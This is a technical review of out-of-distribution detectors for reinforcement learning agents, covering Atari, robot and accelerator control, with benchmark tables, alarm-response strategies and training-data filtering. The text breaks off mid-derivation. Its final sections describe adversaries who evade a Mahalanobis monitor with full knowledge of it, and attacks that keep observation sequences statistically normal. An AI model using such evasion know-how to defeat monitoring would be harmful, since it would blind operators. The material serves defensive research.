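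The failure of the Asterix agent's detector on SpaceInvaders frames seems to depend on where that particular network places images it has never encountered. Nothing in training on Asterix prevents the network from placing SpaceInvaders frames near the middle of an action class. Zhang and colleagues suggest that PPO's features are less informative for Asterix and SpaceInvaders because it plays them less well than Breakout. This cannot fully explain the failure, because the Asterix agent's features were good enough to detect Breakout frames. The similarity between Asterix and SpaceInvaders is not a sufficient explanation either, since the robust detector for a SpaceInvaders agent was 97.4% accurate on Asterix frames.

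The averages for noise also depend on which strengths the test includes. In FishingDerby, a fishing game, the robust distance is 50.3% accurate at a standard deviation of 0.1, 89.3% at 0.2 and 99.1% at 0.3, according to the appendix. The main table omits the weakest strength for this game and two others, and the robust distance was at most 56.5% accurate in those omitted tests. Including all three strengths for every game lowers its average accuracy from 87.1% to 82.3%. Accuracy doesn't measure whether the weakest noise harms the agent's play, so it is unclear how much these misses matter.

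The main and appendix tables give different accuracies for some conditions with the same description. For a FishingDerby agent shown scenes from Tutankham, the robust distance is 62.0% accurate in the main table and 88.5% in the appendix. For the weaker noise in Enduro, the figures are 86.7% and 79.5%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the differences or give error bars, so a single condition is weak evidence. The averages differ less between the tables. For foreign scenes, the robust distance averages 86.4% in the main table and 87.5% in the appendix. The comparison of five distances uses the main table because the appendix covers only two of them. The results for contaminated reference data come from the appendix.

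### Comparing scores at the same time step

Many real faults begin partway through an episode and last until it ends. Clean scores often drift during an episode, so comparing the scores before and after the fault begins can make drift look like detection.

The AUROC is the probability that a random contaminated observation scores higher than a random clean one. Suppose clean scores are normally distributed, and their mean is 0.6 standard deviations higher late in an episode than early on. A random late score then exceeds a random early one 66% of the time, so a tester who labels the late observations as faulty will measure an AUROC of 0.66 even though there is no fault.

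Mittag and colleagues found drift of about this size in OOD-RL-Bench, their benchmark on the simulated moon lander. They took clean episodes of up to 500 steps and labelled the last two thirds of each as faulty. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.66, and a detector that measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge reached 0.81.

To remove this effect, they pair each faulty run with a clean run from the same random seed. They compute the AUROC between the faulty run's scores after the fault begins and the clean run's scores at the same time steps, so drift affects both sets. Under this comparison, the trajectory-divergence detector's average AUROC over nine faults fell from 0.90 to 0.54. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.65, sixth among eight detectors.

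Drift can also make a detector look worse than it is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) tested several detectors on four simulated control tasks. One detector ranked observations by their density under a single Gaussian, which gives the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. For faults so slight that they barely affected the agent's reward, this detector's AUROC was 0.27 on a cart that balances a pole and 0.23 on an arm that pushes an object. In both tasks the agent first moves to a stable position and then stays there. Observations from the short opening phase are rare in the reference data, so they score high even though most come before the fault.

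If the fault changes how the agent acts, the two runs soon diverge. A same-time comparison then includes all the later effects of the fault, such as unfamiliar positions that the agent would otherwise have avoided. The comparison is still suitable for judging whether an alarm would sound, but it doesn't establish that the detector recognized the fault itself.

In actual use, there is no clean run to compare with. If episodes pass through similar phases at similar times, an operator can correct for drift at each time step by subtracting the mean of the clean scores and dividing by their standard deviation. This would suit a robot that repeats one task better than it would suit Pong, where the same time step can fall anywhere in a rally.

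### Fifteen detectors in six environments

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used same-time comparisons to test fifteen detectors. The environments were the moon lander, a two-jointed pendulum called Acrobot, three simulated walking robots and a simplified version of Breakout. They trained ten policies for each environment and treated each policy as one data point, because episodes from the same policy are too similar to count as independent evidence. They used separate clean episodes for fitting the detectors, correcting for drift, setting thresholds and testing.

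A tester can also bias a comparison by choosing a fault's strength after seeing the detectors' scores. Mittag and colleagues instead measured how much each fault altered the recorded data and used five levels of this effect. They could control the effect well enough in 39 of the 54 combinations of fault and environment. Only four faults qualified in all six environments: sensor noise, readings that randomly drop to zero, a sudden shift in all the readings, and an actuator that sticks. The averages below cover only these four.

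DEXTER, PEDM and ACTI all use more than one observation at a time. DEXTER examines windows of observations, PEDM predicts the next observation with several neural networks, and ACTI compares predictions forward and backward in time. The first seven rows of the table give the AUROC.

| | Mahalanobis | DEXTER | PEDM | ACTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 0.753 | 0.907 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
| Acrobot | 0.645 | 0.832 | 0.904 | 0.951 |
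| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 0.890 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.986 |
| Ant (four-legged walker) | 0.916 | 0.951 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| Humanoid | 0.959 | 0.958 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Simplified Breakout | 0.797 | 0.838 | 0.805 | 0.909 |
| Average | 0.827 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.958 |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 38.5% | 20.6% | 22.0% | 12.8% |
| Average delay before an alarm, in steps | 53.1 | 46.4 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
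| Median time per score, in microseconds | 0.037 | 18,439 | 222 | 1.7 |

The Mahalanobis distance came twelfth of the fifteen detectors, but its results ranged from 0.645 on Acrobot to 0.959 on Humanoid. It also needed by far the least computation. A controller that acts 100 times a second has 10,000 microseconds per step, which leaves plenty of time for PEDM but not enough for DEXTER.

Both benchmarks compute the Mahalanobis distance from the agent's sensor readings, so their results are only indirect evidence about a detector that uses activations. For Breakout, a fixed random projection first turns four stacked images into 128 numbers. A policy's features might give better results, because they respond strongly to whatever affects the choice of action, or worse results if the network has discarded the evidence of a fault. Neither benchmark compares a policy's features with the sensor readings.

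ACTI also has an advantage in this comparison that has little to do with its predictions. It corrects for drift and averages its scores over the last 20 steps, while the Mahalanobis detector scores each observation alone. At the middle fault strength, this averaging raised ACTI's AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969. Mittag and colleagues also tested a Mahalanobis distance on each observation together with the action taken, using ACTI's drift correction and averaging. Its mean AUROC was 0.862, compared with 0.827 for the ordinary version. It did much better on Acrobot (0.871) but worse on the moon lander (0.683). Averaging scores over time therefore seems worth trying with activations too, but it probably would not close the whole gap with ACTI.

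The delays need to be read together with the AUROC because the thresholds in this study flag about 5% of clean observations. If false alarms were independent, a detector that didn't respond to faults at all would still appear to find each one after about 20 steps. In OOD-RL-Bench, for example, a detector based on time-series features raised an alarm 73 steps after observations began to arrive late, although its AUROC for this fault was only 0.53.

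The choice of threshold can also matter more than the choice of detector. PEDM had the highest average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench, but it took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm. The benchmark set PEDM's threshold at the highest score in its clean validation data. In the six-environment study, which set the threshold at the 95th percentile, PEDM took 12.5 steps. The environments and faults also differed, but the threshold is probably the main reason for the shorter delay.

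### Faults that leave each observation normal

Nearly all of the four faults that every environment shares change individual observations, which makes them relatively easy for the Mahalanobis distance to detect. It did much worse on several faults that Mittag and colleagues could test only in some environments. The table gives some of the AUROCs for these faults.

| Fault | Environment | Mahalanobis | DEXTER | PEDM |
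|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations arrive late | Moon lander | 0.504 | 0.508 | 0.733 |
| Observations arrive late | Breakout | 0.482 | 0.639 | 0.540 |
| All movements become larger | Moon lander | 0.545 | 0.737 | 0.790 |
| All movements become larger | Acrobot | 0.537 | 0.766 | 0.948 |
| All movements become larger | Breakout | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.727 |
| Movements shrink after one action | Acrobot | 0.501 | 0.545 | 0.622 |
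| Some sensors' values are shuffled | Moon lander | 0.600 | 0.886 | 0.932 |
| Some sensors' values are shuffled | Humanoid | 0.906 | 0.757 | 0.957 |

If every observation arrives k steps late, the score at time t is

$$D_{\text{late}}(t)=D(s_{t-k})$$

The delay therefore only shifts the sequence of scores. A fault that delivers the observations in the wrong order only rearranges it.

The benchmarks delay the observations in a recording, so the delay does not affect how the agent acts. In live use, an agent that responded to late observations might crash or reach unfamiliar positions. The distance could then rise, but the alarm would come only after the agent had started to behave badly. When each observation is a stack of images, the detector may catch some ordering faults. If a fault swaps two images within a stack, the ball appears to jump backward, and the features of that observation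 may change.

Changed dynamics are difficult to detect because what is unusual is the change between two observations. Suppose a cart travelling at 2.0 metres per second normally slows to 1.5 when the agent brakes, give or take 0.02. With worn brakes, it slows only to 1.7. If the cart's speed ordinarily varies between 0 and 3, then 1.7 is normal and the distance stays low. A model that predicts a speed of 1.5 from the previous speed and the action is wrong by 0.2, which is ten times its usual error.

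A competent policy makes such faults even harder to detect with the distance. It responds to the cart's excess speed by braking for longer, which keeps the cart in familiar situations. Haider and colleagues saw this effect when they tested severe faults, such as large changes to the robot's mass or the force of its actions. On the cart with a pole, the policy compensated so well that its reward fell by only 2%. The Gaussian density detector had an AUROC of 0.39, while PEDM's was 0.96.

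In Breakout, the Mahalanobis distance detected larger movements better than PEDM did. One possible reason is that each Breakout observation, like those in the Atari tests, combines four successive images and so contains some information about motion. If so, the Atari detector might also detect changed dynamics. But the result may also be due to how Mittag and colleagues simulated the fault in Breakout. They applied it through the observations, not the game's physics, which may have produced images that the game itself would never produce.

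The Mahalanobis distance should be good at detecting shuffled sensor values, because shuffling breaks the usual correlations. It worked well on Humanoid, which has 45 readings, but not on the moon lander, which has eight. This is probably because a covariance describes only linear relationships. The joints of a walking robot move together in a regular pattern, while the lander's position and speed can combine in many ways.

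### Predicting the next observation

PEDM detects changed dynamics by checking each transition, which consists of an observation, the action the agent took and the observation that followed. Haider and colleagues train five neural networks on clean transitions, each on a different random resample of the data. Given an observation and an action, each network outputs a Gaussian distribution for the next observation. The detector draws 200 samples from each network, which gives 1,000 possible next observations, and scores the transition by the closest one:

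$$\text{score}_t=\min_{b,k}\;\frac{1}{p}\,\big\lVert \hat s^{\,(b,k)}_{t+1}-s_{t+1}\big\rVert^2$$

Here b is the network, k is the sample, and p is the number of readings in an observation. Taking the minimum means a transition counts as normal if any sample comes close to it. Haider and colleagues also tried using the spread of the predictions as the score, but this worked less well in all four tasks. They suspect that the networks often make similar mistakes in unfamiliar situations and are overconfident in them.

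With severe faults, PEDM's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.96 in the four tasks, compared with 0.39 to 0.69 for the Gaussian density. A much simpler method came close, scoring between 0.65 and 0.93. It stores clean transitions and measures how far each new one lies from its nearest neighbours among them. Much of PEDM's advantage therefore comes from using the whole transition, which doesn't require a neural network.

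The Mahalanobis distance can use transitions too. Let x be the current observation and action, and let y be the next observation. If we fit one mean and covariance to the two together, the distance of the pair splits into

$$d^2(x,y)=d^2(x)+(y-\hat y)^{\top}\,\Sigma_{y\mid x}^{-1}\,(y-\hat y)$$

where ŷ is the best linear prediction of y from x, and the matrix is the covariance of the prediction errors. The first term is the ordinary distance, and the second is the error of the prediction relative to its usual size. In the braking example, the second term rises even though the first does not. An operator could apply this to the 50 reduced features of two successive observations. The covariance would then have about 5,050 free entries instead of 1,275, plus those for the action. A linear prediction may be too crude for a game in which a ball bounces, so this version would need testing on real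 activations.

A detector that predicts one step ahead can miss a slowly drifting sensor, because each reading is almost consistent with the previous one and the prediction errors stay small. PEDM's AUROC for sensor drift was 1.00 on Acrobot but only 0.57 on the cart with a pole and 0.65 on HalfCheetah. Haider and colleagues point out that drift reduced the agent's reward less than their other sensor faults did, so missing it may matter less, at least until the drift becomes large.

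ACTI adds a second prediction, which works backward from the next observation to the current one. It compares how likely the transition is under the two models:

$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

The detector then measures how far this difference lies from its usual value at that time step and averages the result over 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues recommend a version that uses only the forward prediction. It had practically the same AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner. These results do not support their hope that the subtraction would cancel out transitions that are hard to predict in either direction.

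The results also suggest that small tests can mislead. In a trial with one policy and no same-time comparison, including the agent's actions seemed to improve the AUROC by 0.09. With ten policies per environment and same-time comparisons, the improvement was 0.01.

### Looking at several observations together

Noise that persists from one step to the next can escape both the Mahalanobis distance and one-step prediction. A smudge on a camera lens, for example, produces similar errors in every image. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, simulated such noise with

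$$Y_t=\varphi\,Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where Y is the error added to a reading, ε is fresh random noise and φ can be as high as 0.95. The agents trained with uncorrelated noise. Partway through a test episode, the noise became correlated over time but kept the same overall strength.

If the noise has the same variance before and after the change, a single reading contains no evidence of the change, but the difference between two successive readings does. When the noise has a variance of 1, that difference has a variance of 2 if the noise is uncorrelated and only 0.1 if φ = 0.95.

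In the simplest test, where the observation was only noise, PEDM's AUROC was about 0.5. Its networks had been trained on uncorrelated noise, where the last value does not help predict the next. When the noise became correlated over time, they kept making the same predictions, and their errors were as large as before. DEXTER uses patterns in the last ten steps, including correlations over time, and its AUROC was 0.89. When Nasvytis and colleagues added the correlated noise to the observations in three control tasks, DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 conditions.

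To turn these scores into an alarm, they add up the evidence over time. If A is DEXTER's score at each step and Ā is its average on clean data, the running total is

$$S_t=\max\big(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A\big)$$

An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold chosen to cause false alarms in 1% of clean episodes. In the noise-only test, the alarm took about 20 steps to sound. With PEDM's scores, the same rule raised no alarm within the 200-step limit. An operator could also use the rule with the Mahalanobis distance, which would help detect a fault that raises every score slightly, but not one that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

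DEXTER was much worse at detecting severe changes to the dynamics. On the cart-pole task, its AUROC for five such faults ranged from 0.55 to 0.71, while PEDM's ranged from 0.90 to 1.0. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute this to DEXTER's need for a window of several steps. That would explain a late alarm, but not why DEXTER scored higher on minor versions of the same faults.

For minor faults, DEXTER's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76 in all ten conditions, regardless of the fault or which of the two robots had it. Such uniform results could be a sign of drift, because Nasvytis and colleagues did not compare scores at the same time step. However, the six-environment study found no significant drift in DEXTER's scores on clean runs.

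Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using DEXTER and PEDM together, since they detect different faults. Adding the distance on activations would take little extra computation, but every extra detector adds false alarms. Three detectors that each flag 5% of clean observations could together flag up to 15%. To keep the total within 5%, the operator would have to set each one to about 1.7%, and each would then miss some contamination that it would catch at 5%.

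## Acting on an alarm in training and in use

An agent must act at every time step, so the operator has to decide in advance how to respond to a flagged observation. The agent can ignore the observation, act on a prediction of what it should have seen, hand control to another system, or stop. During training, the operator can also keep the flagged data out of the next policy update. Each response has a drawback when the alarm is false. Mittag and colleagues point out that false alarms cause needless shutdowns and lead operators to disregard alerts.

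### Ignoring the observation or stopping

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tries three simple responses to a warning on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model for robots: repeating the previous action, sending a dummy action, and ending the attempt. A warning starts after two high scores in a row, lasts three steps and cannot restart for another five, so the robot loses three steps to a single false alarm. With the camera's view partly blocked and the score taken from the network's eighth layer, warnings triggered the dummy action about seven times per attempt, for a total of roughly 21 steps.

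Stopping costs more. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out how many false alarms a robot can afford if every alarm ends the attempt and resets the task. Their monitors predict failed attempts, not contaminated observations, but the same accounting applies. A failed attempt needs a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only the time the robot would have wasted. A false alarm adds a reset and a fresh attempt that were not needed. Suppose a share π of attempts would fail, the monitor catches a share t of those, each catch saves S on average, and each false alarm costs K. Stopping pays only if the share of successful attempts that the monitor interrupts is below

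$$f^*=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{t\,S}{K}$$

In one of their simulated conditions, 13.7% of attempts fail. They assign a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. A failed attempt runs to the limit of 220 steps, for a penalty of 0.23, while a false alarm carries a penalty of about 1.24. Even a monitor that stopped every failure at its first step would do more harm than good if it also interrupted more than about 3% of successful attempts. For the other robot model, that threshold was just over 2%.

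A real monitor has less room for false alarms. One that counts how long the robot's hand has barely moved caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133. With alarms that late, intervening would save resources only if the monitor interrupted less than 1.0% of successful attempts, and it interrupted 7.25%. Each completed task used the equivalent of 0.08 more resets than if nobody had intervened, nearly as much as a successful attempt uses. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues instead chose thresholds to minimize resource use, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on the test data.

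These limits depend on how serious a failure is. All 262 failures in the experiments were timeouts, and none caused damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to ten resets, and stopping immediately prevented that damage, the same formula would allow a monitor that caught every failure to interrupt more than half of the successful attempts. Stopping therefore suits an agent whose failures are dangerous or common. In one condition where 34% of attempts failed, a monitor trained on the robot model's activations did have a net benefit.

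A gentler response also helps. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues programmed the robot to freeze, let go of any object it was holding, back away and then resume. Replacing the reset with this routine made the performance loss from using the monitors 3 to 13 times smaller, although no monitor clearly did better than leaving the robot alone in the two main conditions. The routine could also do harm. In one test with a deliberately weakened policy, 51 of 87 failures contained a moment when continuing would probably have led to success, but only 41 contained a moment when running the routine would probably have done so.

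### Acting on a predicted frame

If the agent can predict its current observation, it can continue while the real one is suspect. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, gave Atari agents this ability. A separate network predicts the current frame from several earlier frames and the actions taken since. The policy then computes its action probabilities twice, for the frame it observed and for the predicted one, and the detector adds up the differences:

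$$\text{score}_t=\sum_a\big|P(a\mid \hat s_t)-P(a\mid s_t)\big|$$

Here ŝ is the observation with the predicted frame. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent acts on the predicted frame.

For each of five games, Lin and colleagues trained the predictor on a million frames from agents that took a random action 30% of the time. They attacked the agents with three methods, none of which changed any pixel by more than 0.003. The detector did better than three detectors designed for single images when half of the time steps were under attack. They counted only attacks that changed the agent's action, because including failed attacks could have inflated the results.

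In further tests, the share of attacked steps ranged from none to all. Agents that switched to the predicted frame kept much of their reward even when a large share of steps was attacked. Agents that responded to the same alarms with random actions did not, so the benefit came from the replacement frame as well as from detection.

False alarms are a problem in this design because the score is high only when the predicted and observed frames lead to different action probabilities. On a clean observation, this happens when the prediction is wrong in a way that matters to the policy, and the agent then acts on the wrong frame. A Mahalanobis detector would work better with the predictor in this respect because its false alarms do not depend on the prediction. After a false alarm, the predicted frame would often lead to the action the agent would have taken anyway. Nobody has tested this combination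 on the Atari agents.

The predictor also needs usable earlier frames. Lin and colleagues let it read frames that the attacker had already altered, because tiny changes computed to fool the policy have little effect on the predictor. Heavy noise or frames from another game would probably spoil its predictions. It could run on its own predictions instead, but errors would accumulate. Lin and colleagues trained it to predict up to five steps ahead, a third of a second at their 15 frames per second. In Pong, detection also became worse with less accurate predictors. They expected the method to suit games and controlled indoor robotics better than open surroundings, where the next image is hard to predict.

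### Handing over to another controller

A second controller can take over for much longer than a frame predictor. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, by Saxena and Scheinker, uses the Mahalanobis distance to decide when to switch controllers. The system is a simulated section of a particle accelerator in which 22 magnets keep a beam narrow and well aligned. A learned policy sets the magnets quickly under familiar conditions. The second controller uses extremum seeking, an adaptive method that needs no model of the accelerator. It oscillates each magnet's setting at a different frequency and shifts the oscillations according to the measured beam quality, so that on average the settings drift towards a better beam.

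The detector does not use the policy network's features. Each observation gives the beam's horizontal and vertical radius, and the slope of each, at 4,000 points, or 16,000 numbers in total. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduces them to three numbers z(s). Saxena and Scheinker trained it on 680,000 beam profiles, which they generated by randomly varying the magnets around an expert's settings. The training pushes the compressed profiles towards a standard Gaussian, so they use a mean of zero and an identity covariance. Apart from a tiny stabilizing constant, the squared distance is then just the squared length of z(s), and the switching rule is

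$$\text{controller}_t=\begin{cases}\text{learned policy} & \text{if } \lVert z(s_t)\rVert^2\le\tau\\[2pt] \text{extremum seeking} & \text{if } \lVert z(s_t)\rVert^2>\tau\end{cases}$$

Extremum seeking starts from the policy's recommended magnet settings, which makes the handover smoother. The operator chooses τ from the distances of the training profiles.

To test the detector, Saxena and Scheinker moved one magnet up to a metre along the beamline, which never happened in training. The distance was roughly 2 to 4 in the middle of the training cloud and rose to 5 or 6 as the magnet moved. It is unclear how well a threshold would separate these two ranges. If the plotted values are squared distances, 17% of points from a standard three-dimensional Gaussian would have values above 5, and 11% above 6. If they are not squared, the training cloud is wider than the assumed Gaussian, whose points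 lie 1.6 from the centre on average. Either way, the threshold has to be set from measured distances, as they propose.

They report no false-alarm rate, detection rate or reward for the complete system, and leave the test of the whole control loop to future work. The nearest evidence is in *Improved Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Control of Time-Varying Systems*. Saxena, Williams and colleagues (2025) simulated the same accelerator, but switched controllers when the beam's average radius passed 70% of the largest allowed value. They disturbed two magnets and moved one of them by up to 15 centimetres during a run of 500 steps. The learned policy alone earned a reward of about 0.8 out of 1 until about step 160, and then deteriorated. The combined controller stayed well above 0.6 through the worst of the disturbance. This supports having a second controller, but it isn't evidence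 for using the Mahalanobis distance as the trigger. A distance might give an earlier warning than a limit on the radius, which responds only once the beam is wide.

After a false alarm, the slower controller, extremum seeking, takes over in a familiar situation. It takes longer to converge as the number of magnets grows, and it can settle on mediocre settings. On a robot, it can fail at the task entirely. In *Planning for Change*, Saxena, Fierro and Scheinker (2026) report that extremum seeking on its own failed to find a useful direction for pushing a block and could not reliably learn to reach for and grasp an object. Their robot therefore uses the learned policy until its hand touches the object. A false alarm before then could leave it groping for the object until the alarm cleared.

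The second controller also has to be immune to whatever caused the alarm. Extremum seeking can adapt to a displaced magnet, but it measures its progress with the same beam measurements that the policy uses. If a faulty sensor corrupted those measurements, extremum seeking would adjust the magnets to improve a false reading.

Handover can help even with an imperfect trigger if the other controller is good enough. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) passes a power-network agent's most uncertain episodes to a conventional optimizer. Handing over 61.5% of test episodes removed 88.0% of the excess cost from violated operating limits, and handing over 75.8% removed 94.0%. Choosing 61.5% of episodes at random would have removed about 61.5% on average, so the uncertainty score selected episodes well. However, the learned policy controlled fewer than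 half of the episodes in both cases.

An unusual observation is not always dangerous, and some systems check for danger directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes one that works out which states a learned controller could soon reach and hands over control if any are unsafe. An operator could require both a large Mahalanobis distance and a predicted danger before handing over. This would avoid many needless switches, but it needs a trustworthy model of the system.

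A single threshold can also make control flip back and forth when the distance hovers around it. A common remedy is to use two thresholds, so that the second controller takes over when the distance rises above the higher one and the policy resumes only when it falls below the lower one. The return may be slow if the second controller creates situations that the policy would never have led to, because these look abnormal even after the original problem has gone.

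### Filtering data during training

During training, a false alarm discards clean data but does not interrupt the agent. Zhang and colleagues tested whether filtering out contaminated observations improves what an agent learns. They trained agents in eight parallel copies of the environment, four of which were contaminated. The first half of training had no contamination, which gave the policy time to learn the basics and provided clean initial reference data for the detector.

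The main difficulty is that the features change each time training updates the policy network. Suppose training shifts the mean of the features by 0.6 standard deviations in each of 50 directions. No single feature looks unusual, but the average squared distance of clean observations from the old mean rises from 50 to 68. About half of them exceed the threshold of 67.5, which only 5% exceeded before the shift. Zhang and colleagues therefore refit the detector on a moving window of recent data.

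The window has to be short enough that its data reflect the current network and long enough to estimate a covariance. Suppose each of the eight copies of the environment supplies 128 steps per update, a common setting for PPO, for a total of 1,024 observations. The agent would then need about 98 updates to collect 1,000 examples of an action it takes 1% of the time, or twice as many if the filter drops half of the data. Many of those examples would come from earlier versions of the network. An operator can store the observations and recompute their features with the latest network, which keeps the features current but takes extra computation. Recomputing does not correct for the new situations that an improving policy visits.

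Refitting on accepted data creates a feedback loop, because the detector's past decisions determine what it classes as normal. If the observations follow a fixed Gaussian distribution, the effect is mild. Each refit omits the most distant 5% of observations, so the covariance shrinks a little and the next detector rejects slightly more, but in 50 dimensions the false-alarm rate settles at about 7%. The loop is more harmful when the agent learns a new behaviour whose features form a separate cluster. If the detector rejects the whole cluster, none of it enters the window, and the next detector will reject it again.

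To guard against such mistakes, Zhang and colleagues check the main detector with a second one fitted to the rejected data. A correctly flagged observation should often resemble earlier rejected ones, so an alarm is doubtful if the observation is far from both the accepted and the rejected data. However, a new kind of contamination would also be far from both. And if the main detector keeps rejecting a new but legitimate behaviour, the rejected data will come to include it, and the second detector will then wrongly confirm the alarms.

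The filter drops a whole trajectory when half of its observations are flagged. This suits algorithms such as PPO, which judge an action partly by the rewards that follow it, so removing single steps would leave gaps in the calculation. It also makes the filter very tolerant of errors at single steps. If the steps of a 128-step trajectory were independent, a detector that caught 60% of contaminated observations would drop 99% of fully contaminated trajectories, while one that caught 40% would drop only 1%. When scores are correlated, the share of trajectories dropped rises more gradually with the detection rate. Contamination confined to a fifth of a trajectory's steps would usually get through even if the detector caught all of it.

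More accurate detection raised the agents' reward only slightly in these experiments, and simpler distances sometimes did as well as the Mahalanobis distance. The rule for dropping trajectories may partly explain this. A detector that catches 70% of contaminated observations would drop nearly the same trajectories as one that catches 95%.

Filtering may also have been unable to increase reward much, because the agents had already trained on clean data for half of the run when contamination began. Even a perfect filter would then have left them with four useful environments instead of eight. The discarded data could still be useful, since a noisy image can come with the correct reward, and an agent that trains on noisy images may learn to cope with them. An operator who expects noise when the agent is in use might do better to keep those trajectories. Filtering makes more sense when contamination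 would teach the agent something harmful, or when it begins before the policy has learned much.

### Rare observations that the agent needs

A filter based on distance removes unusual observations, including some of the most useful ones. In Breakout, a good player opens a channel through the side of the wall so that the ball bounces along the top and knocks out many bricks. An agent that does this for the first time sees frames unlike any in its window. If the filter drops the trajectory, the policy cannot learn from one of its best results. A driving agent has the same problem with near-collisions, which are rare in good driving but show it what to avoid. Some training methods give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations, which the filter would then discard.

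The half-trajectory rule keeps trajectories in which the detector flags only a brief event. If the ball spends 30 of 128 steps above the wall, the filter keeps the trajectory even if the detector flags all 30. But the filter can discard a trajectory if a new style of play lasts for most of it. Comparing distances cannot distinguish such a discovery from a fault, because both are far from the reference data.

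An operator can reduce the loss by letting a random 5% of rejected trajectories into training and the window. If four of eight environments are contaminated and the filter rejects exactly those, the admitted trajectories make up about 4.8% of the data in each update. A robust fit may tolerate that much, though in the Atari results with foreign scenes it sometimes fails at 1%. A person can also review a sample of the rejected trajectories, starting with those that earned unusually high rewards. This takes little work in a simulator, where the operator can replay the episode with clean observations and see whether the strange situation really occurred.

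## Judging the detector against an adversary who knows of it

The attacker in the Atari tests tried to mislead the policy but did not try to avoid the detector. A real attacker may learn about the detector and plan around it. How well the detector protects against such a detector-aware adversary depends on what the adversary can change, and some limits apply however good the detector is.

### What the adversary can change and know

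Wu and colleagues sort attacks on agents by whether they target the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policy. For a detector that reads activations, it is more useful to ask which parts of the monitoring the adversary can corrupt.

| What the adversary can change | What the operator can still rely on | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Observations during use | The network and the reference data | A false observation with ordinary features |
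| The reference data | The network and the current observations | The detector learns to accept contaminated observations |
| The policy's training | The environment, if the operator can record clean episodes in it | A hidden trigger that the features may not reveal |
| The physical scene | The sensors, the network and the reference data | A real scene in which the policy acts badly |

An adversary who tampers with rewards during training changes the policy. An adversary who interferes with the agent's actions does not alter the current observation, so the detector can respond only to the effects on later observations.

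Adversaries also differ in what they know. Lee and colleagues tested their image detector against an attacker who knew its means and covariance, but called this a strong assumption because computing those values requires information about the training data. The assumption is weaker for an agent, because the reference data come from ordinary play and anyone with a copy of the policy and the game could estimate similar values. An operator should therefore not rely on keeping the detector's parameters secret.

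### Why the Atari scores are weak evidence

Zhang and colleagues used the one-step fast gradient sign method, which does not account for the detector. Results for image classifiers suggest that this attack is the easiest to detect. Kamoi and Kobayashi measured how well Lee and colleagues' distance separates clean images from images altered by four kinds of attack. For each attack, they first tuned the detector on examples of that attack. The table gives the AUROC for one type of network trained on three datasets.

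| Training images | One-step attack | Repeated small steps | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.834 | 0.849 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.776 | 0.827 |
| House numbers | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.951 | 0.965 |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for smaller changes to the input, which may be why they affect the features less. Neither attack is designed to avoid the detector.

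In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) found that a Mahalanobis detector on a classifier's features flagged 100% of altered images when the attacker did not know of the detector, but an attacker who knew of it evaded it with no loss of success. A detector with a perfect score against unaware attackers may therefore give no protection against aware ones. The result does not show how easily an attacker could change an agent's action without raising the distance, because the attack made a picture unrecognizable to people while the classifier kept giving the right answer.

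### Typical is not the same as true

The distance measures whether an observation's features are typical of normal play, not whether the observation is true. Suppose the ball in Pong is at the top of the screen, but the agent receives an ordinary frame with the ball at the bottom. The frame's features are typical of normal play, so its distance is too. If all the false frames an agent receives are random draws from normal play, the detector flags them at the same rate as clean ones.

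A better layer, threshold, or estimate of the mean and covariance cannot solve this. The operator has to compare the false frame with something else to expose it. The previous frame may show the ball somewhere that makes the new position impossible, and transition-based detectors use this kind of evidence. But a whole sequence of observations can also be falsified. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer et al., 2022) showed that attacks can reduce an agent's reward while keeping its sequence of observations statistically close to normal, or even identical in distribution.

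### A limit on every detector

The closer attacked data are to clean data, the less accurately any detector can tell them apart. Let P be the distribution of clean episodes and Q the distribution of attacked ones. Any detector raises an alarm on some set A of possible episodes, so its false-alarm rate is f = P(A) and its detection rate is t = Q(A).

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of episodes:

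$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\,\big|Q(A)-P(A)\big|$$

The set that causes an alarm is one of these sets, so

$$t\;\le\;f+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Information theorists often measure the difference between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over clean episodes of the logarithm of how much more probable the episode is under P than under Q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\left[\ln\frac{P}{Q}\right]$$

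With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

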